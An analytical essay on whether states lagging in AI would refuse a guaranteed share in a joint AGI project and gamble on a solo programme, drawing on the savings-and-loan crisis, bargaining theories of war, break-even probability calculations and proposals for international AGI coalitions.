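# Gambling for resurrection by states that are behind in AI

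## What gambling for resurrection means and how it applies to AI

Gambling for resurrection means choosing a risky option, usually one that is bad on average, when the safe option already amounts to defeat. Economists used the phrase for failing banks, and political scientists later applied it to leaders who prolong wars they are losing. The same choice could face a country that is behind in AI. If several states offered it a modest but guaranteed part in a joint effort to build the most powerful AI, would it accept, or would it gamble on an effort of its own that would probably fail?

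### The insolvent bank

The standard case is the American savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s. Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, used savers' deposits to make long, fixed-rate home mortgages. When interest rates surged between 1979 and 1981, thrifts had to pay more for deposits than their old mortgages brought in, and the losses used up their capital. According to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, by the federal insurer of bank deposits (the FDIC), 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent at the end of 1982, meaning they owed more than they owned. Closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, roughly four times the reserves of the separate insurer of thrift deposits, and many stayed open.

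In *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle*, Romer and Weingast (1991) describe how the owners of an insolvent thrift that was still open could gain from a risky loan. If the loan paid off, the thrift might become solvent again and the owners would keep the profit. They had "little or nothing to lose" if it failed, because the insurer, and ultimately the taxpayer, would cover the extra losses.

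Two hypothetical thrifts each owe their depositors $100 million. One has assets of $90 million and is insolvent, while the other has $120 million and is solvent. Each can enter a venture with a 20% chance of gaining $60 million and an 80% chance of losing $40 million.

| $ million | Insolvent thrift | Solvent thrift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owners' stake if they do nothing | 0 | 20 |
| Owners' stake if the venture succeeds | 50 | 80 |
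| Owners' stake if it fails | 0 | 0 |
| Owners' expected stake from the venture | 10 | 16 |
| Insurer's bill if the owners do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Insurer's expected bill from the venture | 40 | 16 |

The venture loses $20 million on average, but it is still worthwhile for the owners of the insolvent thrift, who get nothing otherwise. The owners of the solvent thrift reject it because it would replace a sure $20 million with an expected $16 million (the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). The venture also has high variance, meaning that its possible outcomes lie far from their average. Higher variance helps anyone whose payoff can't fall below zero, because it makes the good outcomes better without making the bad ones worse for them.

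Thrifts did move into riskier business. Mortgages fell from 78% of the industry's assets in 1981 to 56% in 1986, and the FDIC names high-risk development loans as the most likely main cause of failures after 1982. The crisis eventually cost about $160 billion, up from an early estimate of $25 billion. Gambling does not explain the whole increase, because property markets also collapsed in the oil states and some owners committed fraud. Romer and Weingast nonetheless thought that gambling might well explain most of the rapid growth in losses. They blamed Congress, which kept regulators from closing insolvent thrifts and so allowed the owners to keep gambling.

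Later evidence suggests that distress alone rarely leads banks to gamble. *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019) found that financially distressed banks did the opposite, slowing their lending, issuing new shares and cutting dividends. They did so to a similar extent in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, although regulation differed greatly between the two periods. This does not refute the argument that a bank with no capital left has an incentive to gamble, because a distressed bank may still have capital to protect.

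### From banks to wars

The phrase was already in use when Romer and Weingast wrote, and they put it in quotation marks. Three years later, Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, applied it to a leader who continues an unsuccessful war because ending it would mean removal from office. Goemans used it in *War and Punishment* to explain decisions in the First World War, and Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025), in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, still use it for democratic leaders in danger of losing power. The order of the dates suggests that the phrase was borrowed from banking, but does not prove it.

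When the idea was extended from firms to wars, the gambler became an officeholder instead of a firm's owner, and the losses fell on a population at war instead of an insurer. In both cases, the gambler's own position can hardly get worse, and other people bear much of the loss if the gamble fails.

### Being behind and having nothing to lose

Being behind in AI does not by itself mean that a state will gamble. Four conditions need to be distinguished.

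A lagging state here means one with less AI capability than the leader, whether or not the gap is growing. A state may trail for decades and still prosper by buying or copying what others invent, and it would then have plenty to lose from a reckless bet.

A declining state is losing relative power but may still be ahead of everyone else. If China closed the gap with the United States over the next few years, during that time China would be lagging but rising, and the United States leading but declining. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that analysts since Thucydides have treated such shifts in power as a cause of war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes how the United States or China might expect to be subjugated if it believed the other was on the verge of superintelligence (AI far more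 capable than people), and how great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars. A preventive war is also a gamble, but a state usually starts one to protect a strong position while it still can, which is nearly the opposite of the insolvent owner's situation.

A risk-seeking person prefers a gamble to a sure amount equal to the gamble's expected value. A risk-averse person prefers the sure amount, and a risk-neutral person is indifferent. These preferences may shift with the reference point, the outcome against which someone counts other outcomes as gains or losses. The insolvent owner does not have to be risk-seeking to gamble. Even a very cautious owner would enter the venture in the table, because he already has nothing and the venture cannot leave him with less.

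The original idea applies only when the safe option gives the decision-maker about as little as a failed gamble would. The owners of the solvent thrift have something to lose, so they turn down the same venture even though their attitude to risk is the same. Lagging or declining may bring a state to the point where it has nothing left to lose, and a taste for risk may make it gamble before then, but a state can lag, decline or like risk while it still has something to lose.

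### The claim about AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, though definitions vary slightly. Rendall and colleagues use the most competent humans' performance on most cognitive tasks as the standard. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. Much of the writing on the subject is about superintelligence instead, because the writers think it could follow AGI quickly.

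A state that wants AGI could enter a joint project, whose members share its costs, control and benefits, or run a solo programme to try to build AGI first. The part of the joint project promised to a member is its coalition share. The break-even probability is the chance of solo success at which the state would be indifferent between going alone and taking its coalition share.

As of October 2026, the United States leads in AI and China is second. The middle powers, meaning countries with real economic or technical weight other than these two, are further behind. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) says that none of them can match American or Chinese capabilities on its own. A solo programme therefore puts China up against one stronger rival, whereas a middle power's solo programme would be very unlikely to catch up with either leader.

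Applied to AI, gambling for resurrection is the testable claim that a lagging state prefers a small chance of succeeding alone to a guaranteed share in a coalition.

Whether a lagging state resembles the insolvent thrift depends first on what coming second is worth. If payoffs are winner-take-all, the first state to build AGI takes nearly everything, and a runner-up fares no better than a state that never tried. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) writes the winner's payoff as

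(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

where V is the economic value of AGI, S the share of it that goes to the follower, π the probability that the system is aligned (that it does what its builders intend), D the damage from a global catastrophe if it is not, and I the cost of building it. The paper sets S at about zero. That one assumption does for the follower what insolvency does for the thrift, by putting a floor of nothing under every result short of victory.

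Other models do not make this assumption. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the country that comes second still receives a positive payoff, because it can adopt AGI once another country has developed it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, observe that losing the race is much less frightening if AI doesn't give the winner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning lasting power to dominate everyone else. On those assumptions, a state that never wins the race still has something to lose, unlike an insolvent firm.

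A lagging state that has been offered no share of the benefits of AI may have nothing to lose by gambling. Once other states credibly promise it a share, it has something to lose by going alone. Gambling for resurrection therefore fully explains a decision to go alone only if the share is worth almost nothing or the state does not believe that its partners will deliver it.

A state also has no insurer. The owners of a thrift can walk away from a failed venture, but a government that spends heavily on a failed solo programme has to answer for the money and has also given up its share. Outsiders bear only one part of the downside, which is the harm to every country if the programme produced a system that nobody could control. There is also no regulator to close a reckless programme. The nearest equivalent is the deterrence regime proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in which rivals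 would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for unilateral dominance in AI. A lagging state that took this threat seriously would have to lower its estimate of its chances of succeeding alone.

Clear support for the proposition would be a state that turned down a credible share and funded a solo programme that its own officials thought unlikely to succeed. A solo programme would not count if the officials overrated their country's chances, since they would not think they were taking a long shot. Nor would it count if they distrusted the other members, or wanted domestic AI systems for ordinary reasons, such as keeping public services independent of foreign suppliers, with no intention of reaching AGI first. If the state believes its chance of success is above the break-even probability, going alone is plain calculation, but if it believes the chance is lower, something must be pushing the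 state, or the people who run it, towards a bet worth less than the offer they refused.

### Published work on lagging states

No published work appears to apply the term "gambling for resurrection" to states competing over AI. Five searches of the web, preprints and news in October 2026 found none, but so few searches could easily have missed a passing use of the phrase.

The model closest to gambling for resurrection is in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) that has not been peer reviewed. In it, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and ranges from 0 to 1 (winner-take-all). Racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms both states, and that harm can exceed the value of winning. For some combinations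 of these values, the frontrunner pauses because it expects to win anyway and fears catastrophe more, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion".

This looks much like gambling for resurrection, but the laggard's alternative is to pause, without being offered a share in a coalition, and its opportunity arises partly because the frontrunner has slowed down. Other results of the model don't fit a simple explanation based on desperation. The temptation to cut corners is greatest when the two states are nearly level, and if the laggard considers losing control of the technology bad enough, it pauses too.

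Other work discusses the idea only indirectly. A Lowy Institute commentary argues that states will race despite a high risk of ruin because the alternative is "guaranteed defeat". This is the logic of gambling for resurrection, but the commentary applies it to Washington as much as to Beijing. The model by Abraham and colleagues has two identical countries, so neither is behind. Rendall and colleagues come near the idea once, when they remark that automated decisions about nuclear weapons might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They also judge that China, the most capable of the lagging states, does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

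With so little written on AI itself, the case for the proposition has to rest on mechanisms that researchers have studied elsewhere. There are three candidates:

- Contest incentives: where only the best result earns a prize, a weaker competitor can improve its chances by choosing a method with a wider spread of outcomes, even at some cost to its average.
- Leaders' personal stakes: a leader who expects to lose office for accepting a junior role may prefer a gamble that is bad for the country.
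- Reactions to loss: people who see their present position as a loss may accept risks that they would refuse if they saw the same position as a gain.

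## When a long shot is worth more than a guaranteed share

A lagging state that weighs a coalition share against a solo programme is comparing a fixed amount with a lottery. Let V be what the state gains if it builds AGI first, p its chance of doing so, L what it has left if it tries and loses, c the cost of its programme, and s the coalition share, after subtracting whatever the state must pay to receive it. A utility function, u, gives the value that the state places on each outcome. The state goes alone if

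p·u(V − c) + (1 − p)·u(L − c) > u(s)

The left side is the expected value of going alone. The cost appears twice because the state pays for its programme whether or not it wins.

### The break-even probability

A risk-neutral state values every outcome at face value, so u(x) = x and the left side becomes pV + (1 − p)L − c. Setting this equal to s and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

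p* = (s + c − L) / (V − L)

The numerator is what the state gives up by going alone, which is its guaranteed share plus the cost of the programme, minus whatever it would still have after losing. The denominator is the difference in value between winning and losing.

Suppose that AGI is worth 100 to whoever builds it first, the coalition offers a share worth 5, a solo programme costs 1 and a loser gets nothing. A state that is neither desperate nor drawn to risk should then go alone if its chance of winning is above 6%. With a 10% chance, it would expect a net gain of 9, nearly twice the offer, although its programme would fail nine times out of ten. With a 3% chance, it would expect only 2 and should take the share.

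The numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on the ratio of the offer to the prize. Doubling the offer to 10 raises the break-even probability to 11%. Raising the cost of the programme from 1 to 5 raises it to 10%. In this example, a 3% chance of success favours taking the offer and a 9% chance favours the gamble, but it is hard to see how officials could tell the two apart for something no country has done before. A state can change p by choosing riskier methods or stealing a rival's model, and rivals can reduce it by sabotage. The danger of building a system that nobody can control reduces V instead. If one successful programme in ten ended in a disaster that left the winner with nothing, V would fall to 90 and the break-even probability would rise to 6.7%.

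*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) makes a similar calculation for two powers that have agreed to restrain AI development and use special chips to check on each other. It values continued cooperation at 1 and both catastrophe and losing a race at 0. If winning is worth 1.5 and an unrestrained race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a state gains by breaking the agreement only if its chance of winning is above 74%.

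That is far above 6%, almost entirely because the guaranteed share is larger. Winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperating in their example and 20 times as much in the one above. Putting 20 into their formula lowers the threshold to 5.6%. A long shot that looks foolish compared with a nearly equal share looks attractive compared with a very small one.

### What a share would consist of

Proposals for joint projects give some idea of whether 5 out of 100 is a realistic offer. The most concrete is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, though its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the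 other eight would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that had not trained very large models without permission or attacked a member. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%.

The eight allies would therefore average just under 2% each, so the share of 5 in the example would be generous. With a share of 1.9, the break-even probability falls to 2.9%. The allies would also have to invest in proportion to their equity. The note projects that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, and 1.9% of that is about $19 billion.

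Members would get some control as well as profits. Votes would be allocated by equity, so the United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to build into the system or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Any four of the eight allies could therefore block them. Forethought presents the allies' limited influence as an advantage, because a project that left daily decisions to the United States would be easier to agree on and less bureaucratic.

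The model for this arrangement is Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the global satellite communications network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, members' votes depended on how much they used the system, and an American company, COMSAT, managed it for the first 15 years. A comment on the paper suggests that including many countries in such a project removes their incentive to develop frontier AI themselves. On the figures above, a 2% share would remove that incentive only for risk-neutral states that put their own chances below about 3%.

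Other proposals combine money and control differently. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. The allies would contribute money and other resources. In return they would receive benefits, access to the technology and a part in decisions, and the author counts all three as disadvantages for Washington. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* would let foreign governments buy shares in the company that develops AGI, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Some shares in the company could carry 1,000 times as many votes as others, so a country might receive a fifth of the profits but have almost no say in how the company is run.

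A leading country can offer a share without giving up equity. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis describe three things it could share: the resources needed to build AI, such as computing power and training; access to finished systems; and money. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly where it was, from power-sharing, which shifts it. Aid or monitored use of a model would normally be benefit-sharing, while unmonitored use of the best models, or a real say in how to use them, would be power-sharing. The paper suggests that a state might demand power before giving up something as important as its own advanced AI programme.

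### What the state wants from AGI

A government that mainly wants economic growth may be delighted with a fifth of the profits and no votes, while one that fears domination may consider that offer worthless. The utility function u captures this difference. To isolate its effect, suppose the programme costs nothing and a loser is left with nothing. The break-even probability is then u(s)/u(V), the utility of the share divided by the utility of the whole prize. The table applies this to an offer of 5 out of 100.

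| What the state cares about | Utility of an outcome x | Break-even probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prosperity, with the first gains mattering most | √x | about 22% |
| Total benefits, with every unit counting equally | x | 5% |
| Power that grows faster than the share | x² | 0.25% |
| Dominance, which requires more than 50 | 1 above 50, otherwise 0 | any chance above zero |
| Survival, which requires at least 3 | 1 from 3 upwards, otherwise 0 | no chance short of certainty |

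The square root describes a risk-averse state. It values the whole prize of 100 at 10 and the share of 5 at about 2.2, so a twentieth of the benefits gives it more than a fifth of the satisfaction. This function would suit a country that wanted AGI for medicine and higher incomes, where the first improvements might matter more than later ones.

A risk-seeking state might value each outcome at the square of its size. It would then value a guaranteed share of 5 at 25 and the whole prize of 100 at 10,000, so it would give up the share for a one-in-400 chance at the whole prize. A government might think this way if it cared about power over other countries and believed that a large lead in AI would keep growing.

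A government that cares only about survival may accept or refuse a guaranteed share, depending on how large a share it needs for safety. If 3 is enough, the offer of 5 already gives it everything it wants, so a gamble can't improve on it. If it needs 10, the offer is useless and any chance of winning is better. Two such governments could therefore give opposite answers to the same offer because one trusts its partners to protect it and the other does not.

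There is little evidence about which curve fits real governments. Aarne and Petrie reason that a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would value winning 2 to 10 times as much as cooperation, while for a state mostly content with what it had, the ratio would be near 1. They judged 1.5 to be a reasonable balance. The curve may also change with circumstances, since prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, predicts that people take more risks when they think they are losing.

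### What a losing state would have left

The break-even probability in the example is 6% if a state gets nothing when it goes alone and loses. If it would still have 2, the break-even probability falls to 4/98, or about 4%, because it loses less by failing. The value of L, what the state has left if it loses, is one of the most disputed parts of the calculation.

Some writers put the value of coming second at zero or lower. The Lowy Institute commentary describes another country's lead in AGI as "fatal for the loser" and equates defeat with the loss of sovereignty. Forethought argues that governments that believed AGI and then superintelligence were close would see a risk of "total disempowerment" if another country got there first. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* describes one way this could happen, in which the first AGI project becomes a world government. A country outside that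 project would then lose political power as well as a market.

The political scientist James Fearon disputes the military part of this claim in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that because a state with nuclear weapons can destroy some of an invader's cities, an invader with AGI would have to remove that threat almost perfectly, and the defender would have many ways to restore it. The defender could disconnect the computers that control its nuclear weapons from outside networks if AGI could break into them. If AGI made missile defence far better, the defender could smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon concludes that a nuclear-armed state without AGI would remain dangerous to invade and could still resist coercion over its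 vital interests. He admits he has no answer if AGI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders.

This argument is strong for China, which has nuclear weapons, but much weaker for Japan, Germany and Brazil, which have none of their own. It also covers only invasion and coercion, and a country could keep its borders while falling far behind economically.

Clare and colleagues note that AI's economic benefits may spread through ordinary markets. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times, and companies have cut the price of using advanced models. Abraham and colleagues' model, in which the runner-up adopts AGI later, relies on the same kind of spread. But in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warn that AI's current path could exclude billions of people, especially in poorer parts of the world. Today's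 open models are also weak evidence of how AGI would spread, because its owner might have strong reasons to keep it private.

Aarne and Petrie also doubt their own assumption that losing is as bad as a catastrophe, because states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. The assumption that second place is worthless therefore looks most plausible for a country that has no nuclear weapons and little that the winner needs, and least plausible for China. But a government acts on its own estimate of what second place is worth. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AGI can do, whether or not they are right.

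A failed solo programme could also leave a state worse off than if it had never tried. Under Forethought's proposal, a country that stayed outside the project but trained no frontier models would get restricted use of the project's AI, a small equity stake and promises to respect its sovereignty. A country that ran its own programme without permission would lose all this, and members would exclude it from AI-related trade. If failure brought penalties worth 10 (L = −10), the break-even probability would rise from 6% to about 15%.

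The penalties matter only if the coalition would enforce them. If it would readmit a failed rival on the original terms, L would equal s and the state would risk only the cost of its programme. The break-even probability would then be 1/95, or about 1%. Readmission at a reduced share of 3 would raise it to about 3%. A coalition therefore has good reason to announce that latecomers will get nothing, but also to relent later if a latecomer has engineers or chips it wants. Forethought's proposal would allow this readmission, since the project would sell some equity in stages and members would vote on which countries were in good standing.

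Clare and colleagues suggest that benefit-sharing could calm a race by making defeat seem less bad. That works if the state's only alternative to racing is to do nothing, because it then receives the benefits without running a programme. But if the state could join a coalition for a share instead, helping only those that fail alone makes a solo programme less risky. Giving 2 to a state that had failed alone, and nothing extra to members, lowers the break-even probability from 6% to 4%. Giving 2 to everybody, so that members have 7, raises it back to 6.1%, so help for losers doesn't weaken the case for joining as long as members receive it too.

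### Whether the coalition can offer enough

The offer of 5 was arbitrary. If a state has a 10% chance of succeeding alone, its programme is worth 9 to it, and the coalition could offer more than 9. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) explained why an offer that suits both sides should normally exist, using war as his example.

He imagined two states dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole amount. War is therefore worth $30 to each side ($50 on average, less $20), and both would prefer any division that gives each of them between $31 and $69. Such deals exist because fighting wastes money that the two states could have shared. An explanation of war therefore has to show why they missed these deals, not just that fighting was worth more than nothing.

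The same argument applies to AGI if going alone is also wasteful there. Suppose the coalition will build AGI if the lagging state doesn't, and facing a rival programme costs the coalition 1 in duplicated work and extra security. With a 10% chance of success, the state expects 9 from going alone and the coalition expects 89. Any share between 9 and 11 leaves both better off. If both parties are risk-neutral and second place is worth nothing, the acceptable range runs from pV − c to pV + k, where k is what the rival programme would cost the coalition.

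This complicates the idea that being behind makes a state gamble. A weaker state has a smaller p, so the coalition can satisfy it with a smaller share. If p is 2%, any share between 1 and 3 would do. Falling behind therefore doesn't make an agreement harder to find.

Caution makes agreement easier still. A state with square-root utility values a 10% chance of winning 100, and otherwise getting nothing, the same as a guaranteed 1, so it would accept any offer above 1. Fearon thought that most leaders were cautious or neutral about risk when they faced possible defeat in war, since they normally want to keep their territory and power.

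A state that can obstruct the coalition may also get a better offer than its chances of success would justify. Forethought lists threats that could get the United States to negotiate, including a refusal by countries in the semiconductor supply chain to sell it essential equipment. The Netherlands, home of the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, might have almost no chance of building AGI alone and still have a large k. Forethought also lists a threat to build an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker that challenged Boeing. A government might therefore announce a solo programme to raise its share, with no intention of finishing it.

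Agreement becomes difficult when the two sides disagree about p. If the state puts its chances at 20%, it will want at least 19, but if the coalition puts them at 5%, it will offer at most 6. In Fearon's example, two states that were each certain of victory would each demand $80 of the $100. He argued that fully rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement must come from private information or from faulty reasoning, such as that caused by national pride. Talking may not resolve it, because the coalition knows that a lagging state has an incentive to exaggerate its progress to get a better offer.

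Even a coalition that understood its own uncertainty perfectly might make an offer it expected some states to refuse. Suppose it thinks a state's true chance is equally likely to be 4% or 12%, and the state knows which. The state would accept 3 if it is weak but would need 11 if it is strong. Offering 11 guarantees agreement and leaves the coalition with 89. Offering 3 leaves it with 97 if the state is weak and 87 if the state is strong and goes alone, an average of 92. The coalition does better with the low offer, although the state will refuse it half the time. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes this trade-off as the usual way private information leads to war.

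An outside observer could easily mistake such a refusal for a desperate gamble, when the state refused only because it knew more than the coalition about its own prospects. The refusal would also be hard to predict. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that conditions like these make war possible but don't determine whether it happens in a particular case.

A joint project also has to satisfy all its members at once. Economists who study climate treaties call a coalition internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) explains that these tests matter because no institution can force a sovereign country to take part. If three members of an AGI project each had a 40% chance of beating the other two, each would demand at least 39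 out of 100. Their demands would total at least 117, so no division would keep all three in the project. This problem is most likely when members are nearly equal, because a lagging state with a small chance of winning would demand little and leave more for the others.

### States that will only accept control

Control may be harder to divide than money. Fearon's argument assumes that the parties can find a division between all and nothing, and that neither is risk-seeking. A lagging state that wanted dominance could violate both assumptions.

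If its programme costs nothing, the state that squares its outcomes values a 10% chance of winning 100 as highly as a certain share of about 32. By letting the state try, the coalition loses only 10 on average from the chance that the state wins, plus 1 from having a rival programme, so it would never offer 32. A state that cares only about outcomes above 50 is even harder to satisfy, because it would need majority control. Only one member of a project can have that, and in Forethought's proposal it is the United States.

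Fearon accepted that risk-seeking leaders might reject every peaceful division, but he doubted that many such leaders had existed. He compared such a leader to a compulsive gambler who keeps betting until he can expect to lose the state, and named Hitler as a possible example.

Powell later showed that even these leaders have a better option than fighting. If war gives a state a 10% chance of taking everything, the two sides could instead hold a lottery that gives it the same chance without the losses of a war. Powell first made the argument about disputes over things that can't be divided, and credited Fearon with pointing out that it also covers risk-seeking states.

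For AGI, the draw would decide who controls the joint project. The dominance-seeking state would have a 10% chance of directing the finished system and a 90% chance of having no control over it. This is the same gamble it would take with a solo programme, but it wouldn't have to pay for one, and the coalition would have one less rival.

There are precedents for settling disputes by lot, but they are not reassuring. Fearon mentions Mafia families that used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. He also considers taking turns, but notes that nobody seems to have proposed it in 1870, when France and Prussia went to war after a dispute over which prince should have the Spanish throne. Alternating kings would have violated too many conventions. Rotating control of AGI has a more basic flaw, because the first country to hold it might use it to keep control permanently.

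A lottery is no safer. The United States would have to accept, say, a one-in-ten chance of handing the world's most powerful technology to a country that could not have built it, and then hand it over if it lost. Powell compares the problem to arbitration, which saves both sides the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser can't go to court anyway. States have no court that could enforce the lottery's result. In theory, an acceptable lottery exists for every risk-seeking state, but it is hard to imagine one that a government would honour.

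### When the promise may not be kept

Ordinary shares have the same weakness. So far the coalition share has been a certainty, but a lagging state that joins gives up its own programme now in return for benefits that mostly arrive after AGI exists. If it believes that the coalition will keep its promise with probability q, and that a broken promise would leave it with nothing, a share of s is worth only qs on average. The risk-neutral break-even probability becomes

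p* = (qs + c − L) / (V − L)

If the offer is 5, the cost is 1 and losers get nothing, a q of one half lowers the break-even probability from 6% to 3.5%. A q of zero lowers it to 1%. Only the cost of the programme then discourages the state from going alone, and its position is close to that of the insolvent thrift.

Distrust makes cautious states more willing to gamble too. When the programme costs nothing and losers get nothing, a state with square-root utility needs a 22% chance of success to turn down a reliable share of 5. If it trusts the promise only half the time, an 11% chance is enough. Its attitude to risk hasn't changed, but accepting the share is now a gamble as well.

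*Sharing the AI Windfall* lists the usual ways to make a promise believable, including a good record, inspections, treaties, gradual steps, and valuable assets that a third party holds and the country loses if it cheats. It also says these might stop working, because a country on the verge of a decisive lead in AI could soon have enough wealth and military power to break almost any commitment with little harm to itself. The belief that this could happen is enough to make other governments refuse a deal they would otherwise want.

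Powell identified the general mechanism. A side that is growing stronger can promise to treat the other generously later, but it will want to break that promise once it is strong enough. If the shift in power is large and fast, the declining side therefore acts while it still can. In one version of Powell's model, where war destroys a tenth of what is at stake and both sides care a great deal about the future, the declining side prefers war if its chance of victory is about to fall by more than about 11 percentage points. Reaching AGI could shift power much further than that.

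The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a lagging state that acts early gains only a small chance of success, whereas a declining great power may have a good chance of winning a war. Smaller benefits can therefore secure the lagging state's cooperation if they arrive in advance. A state that receives chips, money and technical training before AGI exists doesn't have to rely on anyone's goodwill afterwards to get them. But most of a share's value can't be delivered in advance, because it depends on a system that nobody has built.

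The form of the share therefore affects q. A leading country that runs an AI model on its own computers can cut off a foreign user's access at any moment. Clare and colleagues warn that such dependence could give leading countries influence over the recipients, and add that some leading countries might see this as an advantage. Computing equipment on a member's own territory is much harder to take back.

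Forethought's proposal includes safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have a switch that could shut down its data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the finished model and divide it among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree before anyone could use it. These measures could raise q considerably, provided that the switches still worked against an owner with AGI. But the draft treaty is interim, and the members would negotiate permanent terms within five years of AGI arriving or by 2045, whichever came first. By then the allies would have spent years without programmes of their own, and the United States would still have 52% of the votes.

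Countries outside the founding group would have neither a switch nor a piece of the model. A country in good standing with 1% of the world's population would receive about 0.08% of the equity if some 190 countries qualified, and it would rely on the members to keep paying. For such a country, the cost of a solo programme and the threat of exclusion from trade would be much stronger reasons to stay out of the race than its share.

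## Why competitors who are behind take more risk

In the calculation of the break-even probability, a lagging state's chance of success was fixed, but a state can often raise that chance by choosing a riskier method. The increase depends on how far behind the state is and how widely the method's results vary.

Suppose a country is expected to finish 2 points behind a leader whose final score is already known. The country's own score follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, whose standard deviation measures how far scores typically fall from the average. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the country wins only if it scores more than two standard deviations above its average, which happens 2.3% of the time. If a riskier method doubles the standard deviation to 2 points, the country needs to beat its average by only one standard deviation, and its chance of winning rises to 15.9%. Even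 if the riskier method also lowers the country's average score by 0.5 points, the chance is 10.6%.

The general formula is

chance of winning = Φ(−(g + d) / σ)

where g is the gap, d is the average loss from using the riskier method, σ is the spread, and Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and spread 1 falls below x. The table applies it to countries in different positions, each facing a rival whose score is fixed.

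| Expected position | Cautious method, spread 1 | Risky method, spread 2 | Risky method that also loses 0.5 on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 points behind | 0.003% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 2 points behind | 2.3% | 15.9% | 10.6% |
| Level | 50% | 50% | 40.1% |
| 2 points ahead | 97.7% | 84.1% | 77.3% |

Doubling the spread makes a country that is 2 points behind about seven times as likely to win, but it makes a country that is 2 points ahead more likely to lose. The risky method could lower the trailing country's average result by up to 2 points, as much as the original gap, and still give it at least as good a chance of winning as the cautious method.

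Like the insolvent owner, the country doesn't have to like risk to gamble, because it can only win or lose. But the argument requires the prize to depend on rank. If a country's benefits rose steadily with its own score, whatever its rivals did, a wider spread of scores would gain it nothing on average, and it would still lose the half point. A government that wants AI mainly to raise productivity at home is closer to that case.

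A riskier method can also change whether a country should accept a coalition's offer. In the earlier example with a break-even probability of 6%, a country with a 2.3% chance of success should accept the share, and one with a 10.6% chance should refuse it. A coalition that judged the country by its most cautious plan would therefore offer too little.

### When the leader can respond

The leader's score is rarely fixed, since a leader can also choose how much risk to take. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, modeled an endless race in which both players repeatedly choose between a safe technology, which advances steadily, and a risky one, which advances erratically. Under some conditions, the leader chooses the safe technology and the laggard chooses the risky one. This formalizes the intuition from sports that a player who is behind has nothing to lose. *Dynamic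 Patent Races with Risky Choices* reports a similar result for two firms competing to innovate, in which the follower is more likely to choose the riskier of two paths that require the same effort on average, while the leader invests more.

Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe?*, represented the contest by a single number, the first player's lead. The players' choices make this lead more or less volatile but don't change its average movement, so gambling doesn't worsen a player's position on average. In the discussion-paper version by Cabral and Anderson, each player continuously receives a payoff that rises with its lead but stays within fixed limits. A player who is far behind is therefore in much the same position as the insolvent thrift, because its payoff can't fall much further.

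Anderson and Cabral found that patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. Patience matters because the reward for catching up may come late. For example, suppose a player is two steps behind and earns 1 in each period it leads and nothing otherwise. Moving one step up or down would not change its income in the next period, so it would have a reason to gamble only if it also cared about later periods, when being one step closer could help it take the lead. By the same reasoning, a government that gave little weight to benefits ten years away would have less reason to bet on a long-term AI programme.

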